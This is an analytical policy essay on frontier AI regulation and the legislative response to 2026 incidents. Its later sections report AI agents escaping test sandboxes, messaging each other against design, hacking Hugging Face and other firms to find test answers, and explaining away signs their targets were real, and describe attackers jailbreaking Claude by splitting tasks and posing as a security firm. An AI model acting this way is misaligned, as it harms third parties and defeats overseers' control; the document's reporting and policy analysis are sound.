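New York started with a wider definition. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose computation cost more than $100 million, as well as certain models made by distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one). Hochul complained that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 copied California's definitions and dropped the clause on distillation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency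 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) stresses that companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers. The law also exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities. An office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that created the BitLicense, will enforce the reporting rules.

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the law uses the same two thresholds and adds a yearly audit by an independent firm from 2028. Since a developer can hardly release a model everywhere except these three states, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard.

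The EU's threshold is ten times lower and less rigid. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is treated as posing a systemic risk unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and has indicated that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls computation the most concrete of several ways to identify such models. Their providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, whereas SB 53 requires developers to describe and follow their own approach. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models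 received extra questions.

### How many developers that is

Only a handful of models had passed 10^25 operations by July 2024. A year later Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified 33 that probably passed it. They came from twelve developers, including Google, OpenAI, the French company Mistral, Huawei and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Of those with a numerical estimate, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26, and Epoch labelled its figure for Claude speculative.

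Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models (range 10 to 80) would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148, and 165 above the EU's 10^25 threshold. The two forecasts agree fairly well.

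There are far fewer developers than models, because each developer trains several. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper put the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten. The heavier state duties therefore probably apply to around ten companies. New York's law will provide a better count, because it requires the state to publish a list of registered large developers. The AI Act likewise requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models (the European Commission's *Article 52*).

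A fixed compute threshold soon falls behind the frontier. Epoch expected the largest training run to grow about 4.6 times a year. Grok-3 used roughly 4.6 × 10^26 operations in early 2025, so on that trend the largest run in early 2027 would use about 100 times California's threshold. A model just above the threshold would then be far from the most capable. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. In the meantime, the revenue test limits the burden on small companies that cross the threshold. They have to publish a release date and a contact address, which takes little effort.

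### Model, company or use

The strongest criticism of computation thresholds is that they leave out dangerous models. In the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released previews of its o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie, 2025) uses the small version, o1-mini, as its main example. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Such models perform better when they use more computation while answering, which training thresholds don't count. Another example is DeepSeek's R1, which nearly matched the best American models, although no DeepSeek model is on Epoch's list of 33.

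A model's total computation is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count failed training runs, or the computation it uses to generate artificial training data. If states answer differently, one model could fall under the law in New York but not in California. Outsiders can't easily check a developer's total. When Epoch tested its method of inferring computation from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put many models on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

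Supporters of a threshold can reply that it only has to identify which companies should explain themselves, not which models are dangerous, and a company that releases a small model has often trained a large one too. That reply would be stronger if the duties covered all of the company's models. Under SB 53 the safety framework applies only to frontier models, so it can leave out a future small model like o1-mini. But the law's whistleblower section protects safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from a foundation model of any size. A small change of wording would extend the framework in the same way without covering any new companies.

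A compute threshold wouldn't cover a company that only makes efficient models. Europe partly closes this gap by allowing regulators to designate a model below the threshold. It also counts the computation used for an original model toward the total for any distilled or compressed version, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. California and New York have neither rule.

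Open releases create a different gap. Publishing a model for download counts as deploying it under SB 53, so a developer above the computation threshold must publish its report, and a large developer must also publish its risk assessments. But someone who downloads the model and removes its safeguards is not a frontier developer, because removing them takes very little computation. These laws therefore apply only at the developer's assessment before release, and a serious assessment has to consider what the model can do without its safeguards.

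Ball, who later worked in the White House's science office, and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies rather than individual models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year or plans to this year. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products change quickly and can become dangerous overnight if the firm fails. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve one product at a time because a pill does not change after it leaves the factory. Regulating the company can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method or hundreds of small models working together. The spending threshold should need updating less often because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

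A $1 billion spending threshold may eventually miss some dangerous developers. If training gets cheaper, a company spending $50 million could build what now costs billions. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers may have to move the threshold. They also see the main purpose of such a law, for now, as helping governments understand the risks, and the biggest developers are the best place to look for early signs. This defence of the threshold works for disclosure rules but would be weaker for a rule meant to prevent disasters, because a single company left out could cause one.

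Spending is at least a better test than revenue. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train one of the world's most capable models and still face only SB 53's light duties. California probably chose revenue because accountants already measure it and a company can't argue much about what it includes.

Other critics think both approaches regulate the wrong thing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* that whether an output does harm usually depends on its context. A convincing email asking someone to open an attachment may come from a sales team or from a thief, and the model that drafts it lacks the information to distinguish them. They would therefore put most defences against misuse where the context is visible, such as in the filters that check incoming email. Phone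 companies similarly help stop robocalls.

This argument is persuasive for fraud, but less so for a fake nude of a real person, which is harmful no matter who requests it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some risks arise during training. Users can hardly be responsible for noticing that a model has learned to deceive them.

Rules on use can also bind far more people than rules on developers. In 2025 Texas considered HB 1709, a bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies using AI in decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a business advertising a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the post. That is a good objection to paperwork for lawful uses, but it doesn't apply to a ban on a harmful act, such as the FCC's rule on AI voices, which places almost no burden on honest users.

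### Four cases against the enacted laws

An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the best test of these laws. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The attackers got round Claude's training by dividing the job into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security firm.

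Those methods support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since each request looked harmless on its own. But Anthropic found the campaign by watching for patterns across accounts, which no single victim could see. It then banned the accounts and warned the organisations and the authorities. A duty on the company operating the model can therefore help against misuse, even if a duty to build a model that refuses every bad request can't work.

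The table treats every law as if it had been in force at the time of each case. It adds three cases from earlier sections: the images of people undressed by Grok, the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, and the shootings linked to ChatGPT.

| Case | Offender | Developer under the California and New York laws | Developer under the EU's systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | Not bound | Bound. It would have to publish and follow a safety framework, but probably not report the attack | Bound. It would have to assess and reduce the risk of hacking, and perhaps report the attack |
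| Grok images | Not bound | Bound, but with no duty concerning such images | Bound for its chatbot model. Whether fake nudes are a systemic risk is arguable |
| New Hampshire calls | Not bound | Nobody bound | Nobody bound |
| Shootings | Not bound | Bound, but with no duty that applies | Bound. It might have to report a death in Europe that its model helped cause |

None of these laws binds an offender, because they place their duties on developers. Older laws, such as those against hacking, already do.

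The state laws would have required little of Anthropic because of how they define catastrophic risk. The risk must be that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
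- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The attackers supervised Claude at the important moments, and nobody has put the damage near $1 billion. It isn't clear that they used a frontier model, since Epoch's estimates put Claude Sonnet 4 at half of California's threshold and Claude Opus 4 at one and a half times it. So SB 53 would mainly have made Anthropic's voluntary safety framework binding. That is useful because a company can't then quietly drop a promise that has become burdensome, but it would not have stopped this group.

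The same definition excludes the shootings. A shooting by a gunman who had asked a chatbot about ordinary firearms would not meet it, however many people he shot, because the chatbot would have done none of the three things. Grok's images don't meet it either. xAI trained Grok-3 with more than four times the threshold amount of computing power, and the law would add the revenue of affiliates such as X to xAI's own, but the resulting duties concern mass casualties, not humiliation. The EU's separate ban on undressing tools fits this case and has no threshold.

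Model size is a poor marker for this kind of harm. Epoch searched for image generators and audio models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. The voice software used in New Hampshire also did one narrow job, so it would not count as a foundation model. To cover it by lowering the threshold, a legislature would have to set the threshold so low that the law also bound thousands of harmless developers.

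### Disasters that have not happened

The four cases are a fair test of whether these laws prevent ordinary misuse, and the laws mostly don't. It would be unfair to call them failures for that reason, because legislators wrote them to prevent attacks that could kill thousands. When many small offenders misuse a technology, officials can count the robocalls or fake nudes, see which products people used, and place the duty accordingly. For a rule against mass-casualty attacks, they can't calculate precision or coverage because there are no past offenders to count.

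Cheap tools are good enough for fraud and harassment, so a model's size does little to predict who will cause those harms. Expert help with a biological weapon plausibly requires a very capable model, at least at first, and the most capable models have mostly come from the companies that spend the most. A size threshold is therefore a reasonable guess at which models could contribute to a catastrophe, but a bad way to predict fraud and harassment. Even for catastrophe, the evidence is thin. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the research literature showing that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are particularly likely to be dangerous.

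The break-even test can still limit the guess. Suppose ten companies each spend $20 million a year (an invented figure) on compliance, or $200 million in total. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the law would have to lower the yearly probability of the disaster by 20 percentage points to break even, which is implausible. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, a reduction of 0.2 percentage points is enough. People who disagree about the law therefore probably disagree mostly about how bad the worst case is and whether disclosure makes it less likely, and a famous case of misuse doesn't help settle either question.

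Covering few companies keeps the regulatory burden low, but this approach depends on the danger staying with the companies covered. According to SB 53's findings, models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and California may then need another law. The reporting duty has a similar limit. If a frontier model broke into several companies without human direction, its developer would have to report this as a critical safety incident only if someone was hurt, the damage passed $1 billion, or the model had deceived the developer to escape its controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

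## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and the bills that followed

In 2026, frontier models broke into outside organisations without human direction. They were working as agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by taking actions on a computer. The tasks were security tests that their own developers had set. No human offender wanted the harm, so lawmakers had no obvious party to regulate, and their proposals bind very different people.

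### What the companies reported

OpenAI disclosed the best-known case on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents running mainly on an internal research model got out of a test environment that should have had no internet access. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

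The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages. METR, an independent evaluation group, counted more than 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages and files in its investigation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). About 700 of the agents carried out the attack. One agent, in its written reasoning, called the intrusion "arguably unauthorized". An OpenAI team had noticed early signs in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not know what the team had seen.

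Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst data breach, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live records. In another incident, it published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September, after finding records that the first search had missed.

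Meta confirmed a similar event in August (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Google's Gemini broke into three companies, according to The Indian Express (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). By the end of September, the companies' disclosures also included government websites (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

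### Who the bad actor is

The law cannot treat the model as the bad actor, because a court cannot fine or imprison it. But a rule can treat it as a dangerous product, because models differ in how often they act harmfully. In Anthropic's re-creation of its most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed this danger in Mythos 5, so a rule that bans models that fail a test works only if someone has thought of the right test.

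The facts only partly support blaming the testers. Irregular, an outside firm, built all four environments in Anthropic's cases, and Anthropic traced the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. But OpenAI's test was internal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model then took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Heavy penalties for testers would mostly fall on the people whose job is to find dangerous behaviour before it reaches the public.

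The developer is the strongest candidate. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran their models with fewer safeguards than the customer versions have, to measure what the models could do, and neither watched the tests closely enough to stop the break-ins. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a training failure. In September it withdrew much of that defence. It found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and it admitted that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

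In the developers' favour, they ran these tests to learn about the danger, and Anthropic told two victims about intrusions the victims had not noticed. Whether the rest was reckless is a close question. I'd call Anthropic's conduct careless and, given the signs in May, OpenAI's closer to reckless.

That comparison may be too kind to Anthropic, whose first break-in dates from January and went unnoticed until the summer.

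The whole industry is also a plausible target for regulation, since four companies had such incidents within months. Anthropic searched its records systematically, so its results are better evidence of frequency than a scandal would be. Six of the 141,006 runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500, and a later scan of some 481 million transcripts found no other incident of similar severity. That is rare per run, but companies run hundreds of thousands of tests. The number of companies is weaker evidence, because a company that never searches has nothing to disclose. None of this shows much about the thousands of businesses that use agents for ordinary work.

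### Making somebody pay

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, fits these events badly. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at the companies had told an agent to attack anyone. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring such a charge under current law. Law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the companies' reports would read like a confession if they had described employees instead of agents.

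Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks the first company to have such a break-in could plead ignorance, but later ones could not, because the notoriety of the first case means they know what their products can do. This argument applies better to future cases than to these, because Anthropic stopped its tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around 1 October to close the gap (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Its main provisions, as 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, lists them, would amend the hacking law in three ways:

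- An operator would face criminal and civil liability for knowing that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.
- A developer would face both if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable precautions.
- Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute either.

The developer's test would probably have covered all four companies. They run security tests to learn whether their models can hack, so the argument in court would be about whether their precautions were reasonable. The "should have known" standard also stops developers from avoiding liability by not testing. But it is a low bar for a crime, and Murphy has said that executives could go to jail. Hawley has described the aim as liability for "reckless" design. Keeping the lower bar for compensation and requiring recklessness for prison would match that aim better.

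The listed provisions contain no size threshold, so the bill could also bind a small firm that builds an agent on somebody else's model. Its effect on open models is harder to judge, because developers cannot supervise copies that other people run. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, which they say strengthen defences and make AI more transparent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts their argument. The British security firm Mindgard recently got an open Chinese model, Kimi K3, to produce dangerous instructions.

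Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee worried more about China. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst argued that the United States has to stay competitive in AI. Bailey objects to the drafting, since hacking laws are meant to be neutral between technologies. Hawley answers that an agent is a product, and whoever makes a product recklessly should be held responsible when it shuts down a hospital or a bank.

Ohm would rely more on civil courts. He recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless. The CLAIM Act, a draft that House Democrat Lori Trahan released on 7 October, would also use the courts, by making it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues more generally that liability gives companies a financial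 reason to prevent harm before release.

Liability works only if victims know whom to sue, and in these cases most didn't. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, and Hugging Face learned who had attacked it when OpenAI contacted it. Suppose a break-in does $10 million of damage and one victim in ten would trace it to the developer unaided. The developer then expects to pay $1 million and will spend too little on prevention. A duty to notify victims would raise that expected payment to $10 million. Without such a duty, heavier liability gives companies a reason not to search their records.

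### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control over the most advanced models: monitoring during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. In one clause, the companies commit to ensuring that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.

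Mascellino notes that that clause followed disclosures by three of the signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Google, whose model also broke into other companies, signed too, so the accord covers the companies involved more precisely than any bill does. It also covers training and testing, when the break-ins happened. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The game industry's age ratings worked partly because console makers and shops refused unrated games, and nobody has promised to enforce the accord in a similar way.

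The administration has since given the companies until 31 December to form their internal teams and hire auditors, and minimum standards are due a month later, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An earlier voluntary scheme for federal review of frontier models rests on an order dated 2 June, before the break-ins became public. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained that the government was keeping its framework secret.

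### Switches and standards

Two House members, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that the bill would require developers to have the technical means to shut a model down immediately. Developers would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve the evidence, and penalties could reach $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

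A shutdown switch would have done little in July, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to shut down. OpenAI's first security alert about the agents came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion. The bill's lesser-known duties on reporting and records suit this case better. A literal duty to shut models down would also rule out open release, since developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

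Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on the day of OpenAI's disclosure and cited the attack, but he had published a draft on 29 June. Like the stablecoin proposals after TerraUSD, the bill was already drafted when a case emerged to support it. Its full title refers to access, gatekeepers and "nondiscriminatory transfer", which suggests a concern with competition between platforms. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, was more closely tied to the break-ins. It would direct a federal standards agency to publish standards and best practices for securing agents, as Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

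### Bills that guard the release

Several proposals would let the government block a dangerous model, usually at release, but the break-ins happened earlier. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible, and Anthropic's incidents all occurred in its pre-release tests.

Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating one such bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that developers would have a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks and could go to court if the government blocked a model. The bill would override state AI laws and apply only to the most advanced models, which according to Reuters come from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, it would leave out Meta, which also had a break-in. Cruz has spoken about biological and nuclear threats but not about hacking.

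Anthropic's own draft, which Politico obtained, is narrower still. The Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The reported damage from the break-ins was far below these thresholds, although a judge might treat a break-in as a sign that worse harm would follow. Registered evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a risk. Critics in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) object that a developer is helping to set the acceptable number of casualties. The draft would also displace some state rules on disclosure and incident reports. But the high threshold and the need for a judge's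 approval would protect developers from a government that wanted to punish them for other reasons.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three stronger proposals, which would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department that evaluates models and can block them. They would not override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. That is the strictest rule for protecting the public, but it would not have covered a model in testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, fits the break-ins best because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

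### The proposed ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, has the widest reach of the bills. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI far beyond human ability and any system with listed "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026) argues that existing systems already have these traits. If so, the bill would bind companies whose products have harmed nobody, as well as the four involved in the break-ins.

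Sanders calls AI a national emergency, and on that view low precision is a minor drawback. Some people close to the industry share part of the concern. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Hawley's hearing there was a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028, and urged them to slow down. Anthropic supports a coordinated, verifiable way to pace development. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

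| Measure | Whom it would bind | Link to the break-ins | Would it apply to a break-in during testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | Has a clause on unintended hacking | Yes, but only as a promise |
| AI Kill Switch Act | AI developers | Cites them | Yes, mainly through reports and records |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody directly | Responds to them | Only as guidance |
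| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents | Responds to them | Yes, if precautions were unreasonable |
| CLAIM Act | Developers of agents | Came after them | Probably, through victims' lawsuits |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Makers of the most advanced models | Came after them | Perhaps, through the duty of care |
| Anthropic's draft | Makers of advanced models | Came after them | Hardly, as the damage was too small |
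| MONITOR Act | Makers of advanced models | Focuses on release | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Makers of frontier models | Covers unintended acts against outsiders | Yes |
| Superintelligence ban | Anyone building the listed systems | Came after them | Yes, by stopping the work |

As of 5 December 2026, none of these bills or drafts is law. The accord is in effect but voluntary. Frontier developers are still bound by state and EU rules, and by older laws on fraud, negligence and unfair business practices. The bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a bill would still normally need the signature of Trump, who said after signing the accord that AI firms should police themselves.
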